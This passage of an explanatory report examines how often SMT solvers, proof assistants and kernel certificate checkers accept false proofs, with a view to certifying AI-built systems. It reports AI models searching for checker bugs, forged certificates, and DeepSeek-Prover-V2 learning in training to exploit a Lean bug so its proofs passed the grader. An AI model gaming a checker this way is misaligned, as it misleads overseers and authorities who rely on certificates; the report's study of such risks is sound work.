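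Unsatisfiable formulas need an extra step. No number satisfies "*x* > 0 and *x* < 0", but if the tester changes it to "*x* > 0 and *z* − *y* < 0", the values *x* = 1, *y* = 1 and *z* = 0 satisfy it, because *z* no longer has to equal *x* + *y*. Winterer and his coauthors therefore add the equation *z* = *x* + *y* to the formula, which rules out such solutions. They also join the two original formulas with "or", so that the solver has to refute both.

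Type-aware operator mutation, an even simpler method, replaces one operator in a formula with another that accepts and returns the same kinds of data, such as > with = or × with ÷, and then compares two solvers' answers. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) gives an example in which two such changes turn 2*a*/*a* > *a* × *a* > 1 into 2*a*/*a* = *a*/*a* = 1. If *a* is not zero, this requires 2 to equal 1. But the standard language for SMT solvers allows division by zero to have any value, so *a* = 0 is a solution when 0/0 is set to 1. The solver Z3 made the dangerous kind of error by returning unsat, which means that no solution exists.

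### What the fuzzing campaigns found

Before this work, Z3 and its main rival CVC4 had a good reputation. Users had reported fewer than 150 soundness bugs in Z3 over more than three years, and fewer than 50 in CVC4 over more than eight. Nearly all of these were discovered because another program that relied on the solver went wrong.

Semantic fusion found 45 confirmed bugs in four months, 29 of them soundness bugs. Winterer and colleagues then used operator mutation, implemented in a 212-line program called OpFuzz, and reported 1,092 bugs in the two solvers between September 2019 and September 2020. The developers confirmed 819 and fixed 685.

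Most of the confirmed bugs could not have produced a false proof. In 501 cases the solver crashed without giving an answer, and in 102 it gave an invalid model, with values that didn't satisfy the formula. Another 32 bugs were of other kinds. The remaining 184 were soundness bugs, which in this research can mean either a wrong sat or a wrong unsat, and only some of them caused a wrong unsat. The 157 soundness bugs in Z3 still outnumbered all those reported in the years before the fuzzing began.

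The errors also clustered in certain theories. In Z3, 56 of the soundness bugs involved text strings and 32 involved nonlinear arithmetic on real numbers, the kind in the arm's formula, which divides *v*² by 2*b*. Linear arithmetic on real numbers, which only adds variables and multiplies them by constants, accounted for 8. With equal testing effort, OpFuzz found 27 soundness bugs in CVC4, about a sixth as many as in Z3. An authority that accredited "an SMT solver" without naming the program and the theories would be approving components with very different records.

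The wider campaign continued until July 2024. By then Winterer had counted 1,825 bugs in Z3, CVC4 and CVC4's successor, cvc5, including 483 soundness bugs, of which the developers had fixed 349. *Validating SMT Solvers for Correctness and Performance via Grammar-Based Enumeration* (Winterer and Su, 2024) describes one of the later tools, which generates formulas systematically from the smallest up. The same formulas can therefore be run on old and new versions of a solver, and the results suggest that recent versions of Z3 and cvc5 are more correct.

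*Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) used a language model to read the documentation for Z3 and cvc5 and write programs that generate test formulas, including formulas for newly added features. After about ten million formulas, it reported 45 bugs in the two solvers, of which the developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40. Only 4 of the 45 were soundness bugs, while 35 were crashes and 6 were invalid models.

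Most of the bugs affected only the development versions of the solvers. One developer said they had introduced the reported bug in their last patch. But three bugs in Z3 had survived for more than six years. An authority that approved only established releases would avoid many of the newest bugs, but it would keep the old ones until somebody found them, and it would wait longer for fixes.

For *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026), Maltsis and Winterer ran a general-purpose fuzzer for six months on 27 programs, including compilers, databases and the solvers Z3 and cvc5. They sent 20 reports to the developers of each solver, more than for any other program, and the developers confirmed 18 new bugs in Z3 and 19 in cvc5. The paper doesn't divide these by type, but it describes one soundness bug in Z3. The formula required whole numbers *a* and *b* such that 12 = *b* × (*a*/0.57936). No such numbers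 exist, because their product would have to be 6.95232, but Z3 returned "sat", meaning that the formula has a solution. In a safety check, that error would probably have caused a false alarm.

### One wrong answer and the tools that relied on it

A bug found in cvc5 in 2026 shows how an error can spread from a solver to other tools. It affected the checking of zero-knowledge programs, which let one party convince another that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs. Some blockchains use these programs to protect large sums of money. A compiler turns each program into equations over a finite field, here the integers modulo a very large prime. To verify a property, a tool uses cvc5 to check whether any values satisfy all the equations but break the property. If cvc5 returns unsat, meaning no such values exist, the property holds.

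Many of these equations involve bits, which are 0 or 1. Two bits *b*₀ and *b*₁ can represent the number *b*₀ + 2*b*₁, which is at most 3, and *n* bits can represent at most 2ⁿ − 1. If the equations require such a sum to be 2ⁿ or more, they have no solution. A part of cvc5 called the split solver used this shortcut to return unsat quickly.

The shortcut is valid only if the unknowns are bits. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports that the program compared the sizes before confirming this. It returned unsat for 2*w*₀ + *w*₁ = 4 because the left side is at most 3 when both unknowns are bits. But nothing in the formula required *w*₀ and *w*₁ to be bits, and *w*₀ = 2 with *w*₁ = 0 is a solution.

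A single equation of this kind could make the solver return unsat for an entire program, whatever property the tool was checking. Similarly, a contradictory world model lets every controller pass.

TBTL found the bug while testing its own verifier, NAVe. The open-source version of another verifier, Picus, also uses the split solver. Two more tools, CirC and CertiPlonk, rely on cvc5 but may not use the split solver. On 27 February 2026, the developers accepted a correction that moved six lines of code.

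TBTL doesn't name any real program that passed because of the bug. To find out whether one did, users of NAVe and Picus would have to repeat their old checks with the corrected solver. They would also need to know which version and settings they had used, because an "unsat" result includes no reasoning to inspect.

### Checkers that authorise chip designs

Chip designers already use automatic provers for sign-off, the decision that a design is ready. They often write a reference version of a calculation in a language based on C and a separate description of the circuit that will perform it. A commercial tool called an equivalence checker then tries to prove that the two give the same output for every input. In its marketing, one vendor promises "100% confidence" that the circuit matches the reference.

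In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues tested three of the major equivalence-checking products with a fuzzer called Equifuzz. It generates random reference programs that take no input, so each one always produces the same number. Equifuzz runs the program to find that number, then has the checker test whether the program is equivalent to a circuit that outputs it, which is always true.

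When a checker wrongly rejected the equivalence of a program and a circuit, it also reported the value it had calculated for the program. The researchers then built a circuit that output this incorrect value and ran the checker again. In one case, the program's real result was 1, but the checker had calculated −1. It then falsely proved that the program was equivalent to a circuit that outputs −1. The researchers turned every wrongly failed proof they found into a false proof in this way.

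The vendors confirmed 12 of the 16 bugs found. Nine of the 16 could make a checker accept designs as equivalent when they were not, and the vendors confirmed seven of those. Every bug involved a combination of language features. The vendors' handwritten tests can cover individual features but not every combination.

Donaldson says that the vendors have since fixed the confirmed bugs. He helped to find them, but he is "not fully sold" on how dangerous bugs in verification tools are. A false proof does harm only if the design is also wrong and no other test catches the mistake. The test programs were random, and nobody has shown that any of these bugs let a faulty chip go into production.

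### A small proof requirement inside Linux

Researchers have built a proof-carrying code system, in which an operating system refuses to run certain code unless it comes with a proof. The system is a small working version of what some people propose for AI, and its proof checker turned out to have serious flaws.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, lets users load small programs called BPF programs into it, for example to monitor network traffic. An error in one could compromise the whole machine, so the kernel first analyses each program and rejects any it can't show to be safe. This analysis is fast but imprecise. Suppose a program writes *u* bytes into an 800-byte space and then writes at most 800 − *u* bytes after them. The second write can't go past the end, because *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800. But the analysis records only that *u* and 800 − *u* each lie between 0 and 800,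 so it calculates that the second write could reach byte 1,600, and the kernel rejects a safe program.

The eBPF Certificate Framework, or BCF, is a research extension to Linux that can still accept such programs after a further check. The kernel generates a formula stating that the program reaches the doubtful step and does something unsafe there. Outside the kernel, cvc5 looks for a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. Neither cvc5 nor the user is trusted, so a checker inside the kernel checks each step of the proof, which is called a certificate. For the 800-byte example, the certificate has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

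While formally describing this checker in *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) found 13 bugs in its roughly 5,000 lines of C. Some proof steps had no check at all, so the checker accepted whatever conclusion the certificate gave for them. Such steps made up 7.2% of the proof steps for the 361 program files in BCF's evaluation.

Another bug came from a rule that is correct in ordinary arithmetic. If *a* is positive, *y* × *a* is less than *x* × *a* exactly when *y* is less than *x*. The rule can fail when numbers are stored in a fixed number of bits. The largest signed 8-bit number is 127, so 64 × 2 wraps around to −128. If *y* = 64, *x* = 0 and *a* = 2, then *y* × *a* is less than *x* × *a* even though *y* is not less than *x*, so the rule produces a false equation.

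The researchers built a 13-step certificate from that equation, ending in a contradiction. The certificate does not refer to the program being checked, so the checker accepts it for any program. A kernel running BCF's checker accepted their forged certificates. Anyone who knew of the bug could have used the same method to get an unsafe program past the safety check.

Cai and colleagues' replacement checker, Keel, comes with machine-checked Lean proofs that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is unsatisfiable, that it handles memory safely, and that its running time grows at most linearly with input size. They also ran about 64 million altered certificates through both checkers. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory, and it rejected the forged certificates. Inside the kernel, it was 1.3 times as fast as the checker it replaces.

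On real programs, the two checkers were almost indistinguishable. Both kernels loaded the same 1,226 of 1,588 program files and rejected the other 362. Years of ordinary use might never have revealed that BCF's checker would accept a forged proof of any claim.

### Would a proof from the solver be enough?

The stored proofs that de Moura defends would solve much of the problem if solvers always produced them and a much smaller program checked them. At the time of the 2020 campaign, Z3 had more than 436,000 lines of code and CVC4 more than 238,000. If a separate program checks every unsat answer, a mistake anywhere in the solver's search can cause a failed check but not a false certificate. A sound checker for finite-field proofs would have rejected cvc5's faulty shortcut, because no valid rule allows that step without evidence that the unknowns are bits.

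Even a small checker can be unsound. BCF moved the search out of the kernel and kept only the checking inside, but the 5,000 lines of checking code still contained 13 bugs.

Proving the checker correct removes many of these errors but introduces new things to trust. Keel depends on an accurate description of computer arithmetic, a model of the C language, a program that prints the C code, and the C compiler. Its guarantee also depends on Lean, whose kernel has had bugs. The existing Linux analysis still generates the formula, so Keel can't catch a danger that the formula leaves out.

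Proofs must also be reasonably small and in a format the checker can read. BCF's format covers true-or-false logic and fixed-width integers, so it could not be used for finite fields or for the real numbers in the arm's stopping distance. An earlier attempt to use proof-carrying code for BPF produced very large proofs, and its developers abandoned it. Proofs in BCF's format are rarely too large, and either checker handles 98.6% of the certificates in about 13 microseconds. It is much harder to say whether proofs about a complicated AI system would be as manageable.

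### Why a bug count is not an error rate

None of these figures gives the chance that a particular certificate is wrong, because one bug might affect a million certificates or none. The 184 soundness bugs that OpFuzz found could all be in code that real users almost never run, or a single one could invalidate every proof in some industry.

Dividing the number of failures by the number of tests doesn't show how often solvers accept false claims either. In the Once4All campaign, 727 of about ten million formulas triggered a bug, or roughly one in 14,000. But the researchers built those formulas from ones that had caused bugs before, to find as many failures as possible. Most of the failures were also crashes, in which the solver doesn't accept a false claim.

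The fall from 184 soundness bugs to 4 is encouraging, but the campaigns used different tools, ran for different lengths of time and tested different versions. Donaldson observes that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends as much on how reliable the program already is, including how much it has already been fuzzed, as on how clever the fuzzer is. In a 24-hour trial by Sun and colleagues, none of the older fuzzers, including OpFuzz, found more than three of the known bugs in recent versions of the solvers. Even the best fuzzer in that trial usually executed less than half of the solvers' code.

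To estimate an error rate, an authority would need a random sample of real certificates and a better checker to recheck them. The Keel experiment comes close. BCF's checker accepted 1,522 of the 1,891 stand-alone certificates from its own evaluation, and Keel also accepted all 1,522. If these were a random sample of honest certificates, and if Keel is right about every one, the false acceptance rate would be below about 0.2%, with 95% confidence.

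That estimate doesn't cover certificates written by someone who wants to cheat. The researchers forged certificates to exploit a known bug in the same checker, and it accepted all of them. An authority would therefore need separate estimates for honest mistakes and deliberate attacks. The estimate for attacks depends mainly on whether an applicant, or an AI system working for one, can find a bug before the developers do.

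## How often proof assistants accept false proofs

Proof assistants have a much better record than SMT solvers, because bugs in most of their code can't make them accept a false theorem. Still, Rocq, Isabelle, HOL Light and Mizar have all had soundness bugs. For decades these bugs turned up slowly and did no visible harm, but in 2026 AI models began to find them within days.

### The record before AI search

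The developers of Rocq, formerly Coq, keep an unusually detailed public list of its critical bugs, *critical-bugs.md*. The copy supplied with version 8.20 (2024) has 56 entries going back to version 8.0 (2004), or nearly three a year. Researchers often give a lower figure of about one critical bug a year. The difference is partly one of definition, since the list also counts memory errors, library axioms that conflict with the logic, and a bug that probably nobody could exploit.

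Some of the mistakes are mundane. To calculate faster, Rocq can translate its definitions into the programming language OCaml. At one time, two different names could become the same in translation, which allowed a user to identify True with False. Rocq could also confuse a type's constructors, the basic ways of making a value of that type, if there were more than 256 of them, though few people would ever write such a type. The developers estimate the risk of meeting many of the bugs by accident, with ratings such as "low" and "unprobable by chance".

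A bug that Tassi found in 2014 was more worrying, because the developers thought users could trigger it by mistake. Rocq left out some consistency conditions when it saved a compiled file. Tassi noticed this by running coqchk, a separate checker that comes with Rocq, on a large mathematical library. This seems to be a case of a second checker catching what the kernel missed, which Paulson said he had never heard of, although coqchk comes from the same developers.

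Bugs could also survive for many years. A mistake in how Rocq compares modules was probably present from version 7.4 until version 8.15.0, and a mistake in its handling of names was still open in 8.20. An attacker who knew everything on the list could have proved False in any version released over those two decades. The earlier calculation about several checkers assumed that an attacker has a usable bug on 10% of days. For Rocq, such a bug existed on close to 100% of days, and attackers only had to find it.

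The amount of work a kernel does is part of the explanation. Paulson traces several of Rocq's soundness bugs to its handling of pattern matching and recursive functions inside the kernel. A kernel that accepts recursive definitions directly must check that every function eventually stops. Otherwise someone could define a number *n* as *n* + 1, and subtracting *n* from both sides would give 0 = 1. Isabelle constructs recursive functions from simpler definitions outside the kernel, so a mistake there can't produce a contradiction. Paulson says Isabelle has had few soundness bugs, though more than HOL Light or HOL4, another prover in the same family. A short list of known bugs may also mean that fewer people looked for them, or that nobody wrote them down.

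Even very small kernels have had errors in substitution, which replaces a variable with an expression. For every number *x*, there is a number *y* different from *x*. If a program simply replaces *x* with *y* in that true statement, it gets "there is a number *y* different from *y*", which is false. In the exchange that Schmalz started, Mark Adams wrote that most or perhaps every HOL system had at some point had errors in operations like this.

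In the best-known case of Isabelle accepting a false proof, which Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described in 2015, two definitions depended on each other. One defined a type T whose members are True and *c*, where *c* is a truth value. The other defined *c* as the statement that T has more than one member. If *c* is true, T contains only True, so *c* is false. If *c* is false, T contains both True and False, so *c* is true. Isabelle checked for circular definitions, but the check missed circles that passed through a type.

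Mizar, which dates from 1973, has no small kernel. While rewriting its checker in another programming language, Carneiro found four ways to prove False (*Reimplementing Mizar in Rust*, 2023).

One of them relied on Mizar storing exponents as 32-bit integers, which run from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1. Carneiro took a whole number *x* greater than 1 and squared it repeatedly, doubling the exponent each time. After 31 squarings the exponent should have been 2³¹, but it wrapped round to −2³¹, and one more squaring turned it into 0. Mizar therefore treated *x* to the power 2³², multiplied by *x*², as equal to *x*². Carneiro could also prove that this product is in fact much larger than *x*².

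Another bug concerned statements written with dots, such as "1 + 1 ≠ 3 and … and 2 + 2 ≠ 3". This example can mean that no whole number from 2 to 4 equals 3, which is false, or that *i* + *i* ≠ 3 for *i* = 1 and *i* = 2, which is true. Mizar stored the two meanings separately but compared such statements only by their two ends, which are the same for both meanings. A proof of the true statement could therefore pass as a proof of the false one. Carneiro's new checker had the same bug because the fault was in the method, which he had translated faithfully.

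Mizar's library had 1,434 articles and more than 65,000 theorems, and none was a false statement accepted because of the four bugs. Treating the theorems as independent samples would put the rate of such errors below about 1 in 20,000, with 95% confidence, though they aren't really independent because theorems build on one another. Carneiro's checker also follows the original so closely that it could easily share other mistakes. But the result agrees with Paulson's long experience, and no published theorem appears to have been overturned because of a soundness bug in Rocq, Isabelle or Mizar.

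Some true theorems had faulty proofs. Carneiro found another bug, apparently harmless, that had helped proofs pass in 46 articles, about 3% of the library. In each case, the author only had to import one more set of basic facts. Correcting the bug with the dots also broke some of the library's proofs, which its maintainers then repaired.

### Seven proofs of False in about 72 hours

All of that evidence comes from people trying to prove true theorems. In March 2026, Stérin instead had Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of False, with hints from experts, in Rocq and three checkers for Lean: the official kernel, nanoda, and lean4lean, which is written in Lean. With about 72 hours of compute, Claude found seven proofs in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in the official kernel.

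At the average rate of Rocq's public list, seven bugs would take two and a half years to turn up, or seven years at one a year. The experiment doesn't show that Lean's kernel was safer than Rocq's, because the hints for Rocq were more precise. The failure to find a bug in Lean's kernel also didn't mean very much, as people learned that summer.

Two Rocq bugs that became public in 2026 show how little an exploit may need. One involves universes, the levels into which Rocq sorts types to prevent paradoxes like that of the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. A user can switch off the universe check inside one module. OSV's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* describes how Rocq restored the main setting at the end of the module but left a second copy switched off. Rocq would then report that the check was on, but the kernel still accepted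 terms that break the universe rules, so a user could prove False with a known paradox.

An entry in Red Hat Bugzilla describes a bug in Rocq's check that recursive functions stop. If several functions called each other and none called itself, Rocq wrongly treated certain inputs as unchanged from one call to the next. The check therefore accepted a function that never stops, which made it possible to define a number equal to its own successor and so prove False. Rocq's command for listing a proof's assumptions reported none for this proof. The bug was present from version 8.20 until version 9.2.0.

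### Lean from July to September 2026

A Lean file can contain malicious code that tampers with a kernel running in the same process. Lean's developers therefore recommend the tool comparator for proofs that may be written to deceive. Comparator exports the proof to a file, which a kernel checks separately. This step blocked some of the 2026 bugs but not others.

| Soundness bug | Fixed in | What an attacker needed |
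|---|---|---|
| Stray variables in hidden definitions | 4.32.1, 22 July | Hostile program in the kernel's process |
| Unchecked part of a nested type (the false Collatz disproof) | 4.32.2, 28 July | Crafted proof; survived export |
| Fault in the module system | 4.33.0, 10 August | Hostile program in the kernel's process |
| Clash with the kernel's internal names | 4.33.0, 10 August | Hostile program in the kernel's process |
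| Failure to recognise some types as statements | 4.33.0, 10 August | Crafted proof; survived export |
| Equality results that depended on earlier questions | 4.34.0, 14 September | Crafted proof; survived export |
| Data taken out of a proof | 4.34.0, 14 September | Crafted proof; survived export |
| Overflowing memory counter (in the runtime) | 4.34.0, 14 September | Crafted input and at least 18 GB of free memory |

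That is eight soundness bugs in under eight weeks, or about one a week, in a program that had gone years with very few.

Patrick Hulin found the stray-variable bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A definition's content must make sense on its own, so it can't refer to a variable that exists only in some other context. The kernel enforced this for ordinary definitions and theorems but not for definitions whose content is hidden from later proofs. According to Lean (2026), a hostile program in the kernel's process already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug gave attackers no new ability. An authority using comparator could have ignored it.

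An authority could not have ignored the Collatz bug, which Lean (2026) warned that people could exploit even through comparator. OpenAI's Daniel Selsam then helped Lean's developers search for more bugs, and they made six corrections to the kernel. Lean (2026) classes three as fixes for soundness bugs and one as a fix for a possible soundness bug. The other two fixed mistakes with no known way to prove False. Only one of the six bugs persisted after export, and nanoda caught all six, so an authority that ran nanoda as well as comparator would have been safe from them.

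De Moura published a postmortem of the Collatz bug on 1 August and a second postmortem on 24 August, as the search for bugs continued. Version 4.34.0 then fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of False, which Selsam had found using OpenAI's internal models. According to Lean (2026), all three need deliberately constructed input and matter to people who check proofs from sources they don't trust. A regulator would check such proofs every day.

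One of these bugs came from a shortcut for comparing expressions. The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition never gives a false match, but it can miss a real one, so it may match A with B and B with C but not A with C. To save time, the kernel grouped matching expressions, which put A, B and C together. Whether A matched C therefore depended on which comparisons the kernel had already made.

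Selsam's models exploited this to make the kernel generate a faulty rule for proofs by induction. In such a proof, one assumes that a statement holds for a number and then shows that it holds for the next. The kernel's computation rule left out that assumption, which led to a proof of False. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, which developers use to check that a kernel rejects the exploit, is about 5,500 lines long, too long for anyone to write by accident. Nanoda rejected both exploits that an OpenAI agent produced.

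Nanoda did accept a false proof that exploited the next bug. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must prevent anyone from extracting data from a proof. Suppose one proof that a whole number exists uses 0 as its example, and another uses 1. Because the proofs count as equal, extracting the examples would give 0 = 1. A function in the kernel checked whether this restriction applied. When it couldn't determine whether something was a statement, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the input, so the kernel skipped the restriction. The developers believe lean4lean doesn't have this bug.

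### Errors in the compiler and runtime

A kernel can go wrong because of the software it runs on. The last bug in the table was in Lean's runtime, which manages memory. The runtime counts the references to each piece of data and frees the memory when the count reaches zero. The count had 32 bits, so an attacker could push it past its maximum and make it wrap round. The runtime might then free memory that the kernel was still using, and Selsam's models extended this into a proof of False. Kernels built on a different runtime were unaffected.

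Version 4.34.0 also requires a recent release of GMP, an outside library for arithmetic on very large numbers, because bugs in older releases could make Lean unsound in rare cases. Reading every line of the kernel would not have revealed either problem. De Moura says Lean can now recheck proofs with a version of the official kernel whose hardened memory allocator stops the check when it detects corrupted memory.

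The security company Trail of Bits published a different kind of case in September 2026. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows a few lines that Lean marked as a correct proof of the theorem. Anthropic's real formal proof took 13 million lines. The Trail of Bits researchers had been using GPT-5.6 to test a new way of reviewing code.

The flaw was in a function that extracts part of a text string. For a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition of the function returns an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Lean could therefore prove that the result was empty by ordinary evaluation and that it wasn't empty by running compiled code. Fermat's Last Theorem was then proved from this contradiction.

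This bug was outside the kernel. Lean users can choose to accept the result of compiled code as a proof step. When they do, Lean records an extra axiom, which shows that the proof also relies on the compiler. An authority that rejected every proof with an unapproved axiom would have rejected this one. That rule gives no protection against the overflowing counter, which corrupts the kernel's own memory. According to Trail of Bits, a Lean developer proposed a fix for the memory error about 90 minutes after the company reported it. Fixing the mismatch between the definition and the compiled code took five days.

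### When a system is optimised to get proofs accepted

People who write proofs in good faith often make mistakes, but a mistake almost never has the exact form needed to trigger a kernel bug, so the kernel rejects it and they try again. When a proof search tries to prove something false, such as that an unsafe robot arm will never enter its marked zone, no valid proof exists, so any proof that the kernel accepts must exploit a bug. The certificate for that proof does not show the attempts that the kernel rejected.

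Hypothetically, suppose one in 100 million attempts to prove a false statement triggers a bug that lets the proof through. A person who tries 100 times has a one-in-a-million chance of success. An AI system that tries 10 million times has an almost 10% chance, even if it chooses its attempts at random.

Training can increase that chance. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many proofs, a checker marks them, and training makes the patterns that pass more common. This includes any trick that passes by luck, because it earns the same reward as a valid proof.

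The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in this way and released it in 2025. The smaller version of the model seemed to solve some university competition problems that the larger one couldn't, because its proofs exploited a bug that stopped DeepSeek's old version of Lean from reporting an error. The bug was outside the kernel, so a separate kernel check of the finished theorems should have exposed it. The model had still learned to satisfy the software that graded it without proving the theorems.

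The DeepSeek case is compatible with Breitner's remark that, publicity stunts aside, he hasn't seen an AI agent exploit Lean's bugs unasked. The model didn't need to search for a bug, because training could reward it for using one it found by chance.

A report on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) describes a Lean exploit that required a hostile program to register an ill-formed definition. It also required two expressions with the same hash, a short number that a program computes from longer data. An honest user is very unlikely to produce both by accident, but an attacker who can read the source code and understands the kernel can set out to do it. AI models that are good at finding security flaws make that understanding easy to gain.

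Some Lean users had asked for protection against false proofs before the 2026 bugs appeared. In Lean's public chat in May 2025, Rute (2025) called for a checker that user code could not exploit in any known way, even if it sometimes rejected a valid proof. Rute wanted developers to treat any case where Lean accepted a false proof like a kernel bug, wherever in the software the fault lay.

The volume of AI-written proofs also matters, even when nobody is cheating. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. The 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days. Lean's main mathematical library has 2.5 million lines, and the founder of one project has asked people to imagine the next trillion. If a kernel bug let through one false step in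 every 10 billion lines, it would almost certainly not have affected the existing library, but it would let through about 100 false steps in a trillion lines.

### Does finding and fixing bugs make a checker safer?

Lean's developers can reasonably answer that its kernel is much better now than it was in June 2026. They have fixed every bug in the table, and the exploits they turned into tests will stop some old mistakes from coming back. They also added broader checks. For example, the kernel now examines the induction rules it generates, so it might catch a faulty rule caused by a bug nobody has found yet. Breitner describes the discoveries as a short spike. Most came from people who reported what they found and didn't use it to get anything certified.

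A checker with a few obscure bugs can be far better than no checker. According to Buzzard's Xena blog, a sign error had led by 12 November to the retraction of three of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. None of the three came with Lean code, and proof checkers are good at catching ordinary mistakes such as sign errors.

The argument from repair is weaker if developers keep changing the kernel. Several of Rocq's bugs came with new features, and the fault in its check on recursive functions was introduced in 2024, after twenty years of corrections. Lean's developers are now reworking their kernel to simplify its logic. That should help in the long run, but any large change can also introduce mistakes.

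The number of bugs found also depends on who is searching. Claude Opus 4.6 found no bugs in Lean's official kernel in March, GPT-5.6 Sol helped to find one in July, and OpenAI's internal models found more after the developers had made a round of fixes. Some of those bugs were probably there in March. A few months without a new bug may therefore mean only that the current models have found what they can. If an applicant has a stronger model than the authority's testers, the applicant may find the next bug first.

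An authority could roughly estimate how many bugs remain in a kernel by having two teams search the same version without sharing results. Suppose one team finds six bugs, the other finds five, and three are the same. The first team found three of the second team's five, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the bugs, there are about ten in total. Together the teams have found eight, which leaves about two. This estimate is likely to be too low, since both teams will tend to miss the bugs that are hardest to find, and a stronger model might find those later.

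Rerunning old proofs after a fix can be quick. Carneiro's checker checks the entire Mizar library in 11.8 minutes on eight processor cores. But the results need careful interpretation, as the 46 articles that relied on a faulty step show. If a corrected checker rejects an old proof, somebody has to find out whether the proof needs one more line or can't be repaired.

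## Whether separately written checkers fail separately

An authority gains more from running several kernels if they make their mistakes on different proofs. Researchers have studied this with ordinary programs since the 1980s, and the false Collatz disproof was an unplanned test of the Lean developers' own checkers.

### Monoculture and the CrowdStrike outage

In 2003, Dan Geer and six other security specialists warned that one worm could disable most of the world's computers at once, because most ran Microsoft's operating systems. They called this a monoculture, after the planting of a single crop, which a single disease can destroy. The argument would apply even if Windows were better than its competitors, because a better system that everybody used would also fail everywhere at once. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, notes that others have since extended the argument to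 machine-learning models that many products share.

The clearest large case is the CrowdStrike crash of 19 July 2024, which involved no attacker. CrowdStrike's Falcon security software runs deep inside Windows on its customers' machines. That morning the company sent out a small file of new detection rules that used 21 input values. The software supplied only 20, so it read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's validation program had passed the file before release because the program was also written as if the software supplied 21 values.

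CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and the insurance company Parametrix put the direct losses of the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

Geer and his coauthors wanted organisations to use different operating systems, so that one flaw would affect only some of them. An authority could likewise have some makers of robot arms use one proof checker and the rest another. If the makers are honest, a flaw in one checker then voids only some of the certificates. But a dishonest maker who could choose would pick whichever checker it knew how to fool.

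Running every proof through both checkers protects better against cheating, because a false proof then succeeds only if both accept it. Engineers have long used a similar method, N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the computer takes a vote on the results.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The case for N-version programming originally assumed that the versions would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes their experimental design and repeats it with AI.

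Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write the same program in Pascal without talking to each other. The program receives a set of radar points, tests 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 output bits differed from a reference program's output.

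The versions were good individually, and 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, and on a few tests as many as eight failed. Although the students had worked separately, they had found the same parts of the problem hard. Later work by the same team traced most of the shared failures to a few mistakes, mainly in the geometry.

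### The same experiment with AI coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to five AI coding systems, running 23 models between them, and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In the million-test campaign, 27 of those 48 made no mistakes, while the worst failed 10,469 tests.

If the 48 versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 tests. They failed together on 429, 3.7 times as many. Writing the versions in different languages didn't prevent shared failures. Failure patterns could be compared for 146 pairs of versions in different languages, and in 81 of them both versions failed on exactly the same tests.

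Most of the overlap came from two of the 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle may contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) fit inside a circle of radius 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. If the given radius is 3, the points fit, but the faulty versions report that they don't. The specification was clear about this test, but for two other conditions it was ambiguous about how to measure an angle, and some versions used a different method from the reference program.

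Ron and colleagues still conclude that N-version programming is useful. They simulated all 17,296 possible teams of three versions, with each team giving the majority's answer. Single versions failed 387 tests on average, while teams failed 131. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because the worst version accounts for more than half of all individual failures. Without it, the average single version fails about 173 tests.

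A proof authority could reject any proof that even one checker rejects, which works much better in this experiment than majority voting. Of the 17,296 teams, 15,966 (92%) contain at least one of the 27 versions that made no mistakes. If teams answered only when all their members agreed, these 15,966 would never have given a wrong answer in the million tests, though they would sometimes have given no answer. Under majority voting, only 68% of teams had no failures.

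In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested solutions to 224 programming-contest problems, written by twelve language models in five programming languages. They counted a solution as reliable if it passed every test for its problem. Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. Independent failures would have raised it to around 0.95, so voting achieved less than half of the gain expected under independence. When the same model wrote all the solutions, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain.

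Changing the model helped far more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request. An authority that wants checkers with different weaknesses should therefore care more about who or what wrote them than about which languages they are written in.

### Why hard inputs make failures coincide

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained in 1985 why writing programs separately doesn't guarantee that they fail separately. They considered a version picked at random from all the programs that people might write for a specification. θ(*x*) is the chance that this version fails on the input *x*, so harder inputs have a higher θ.

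Now pick two versions, with no communication between their authors. On a particular input *x*, both fail with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*) = θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs, which E[ ] stands for, gives the chance that both fail on a random input:

P(both fail) = E[θ²]

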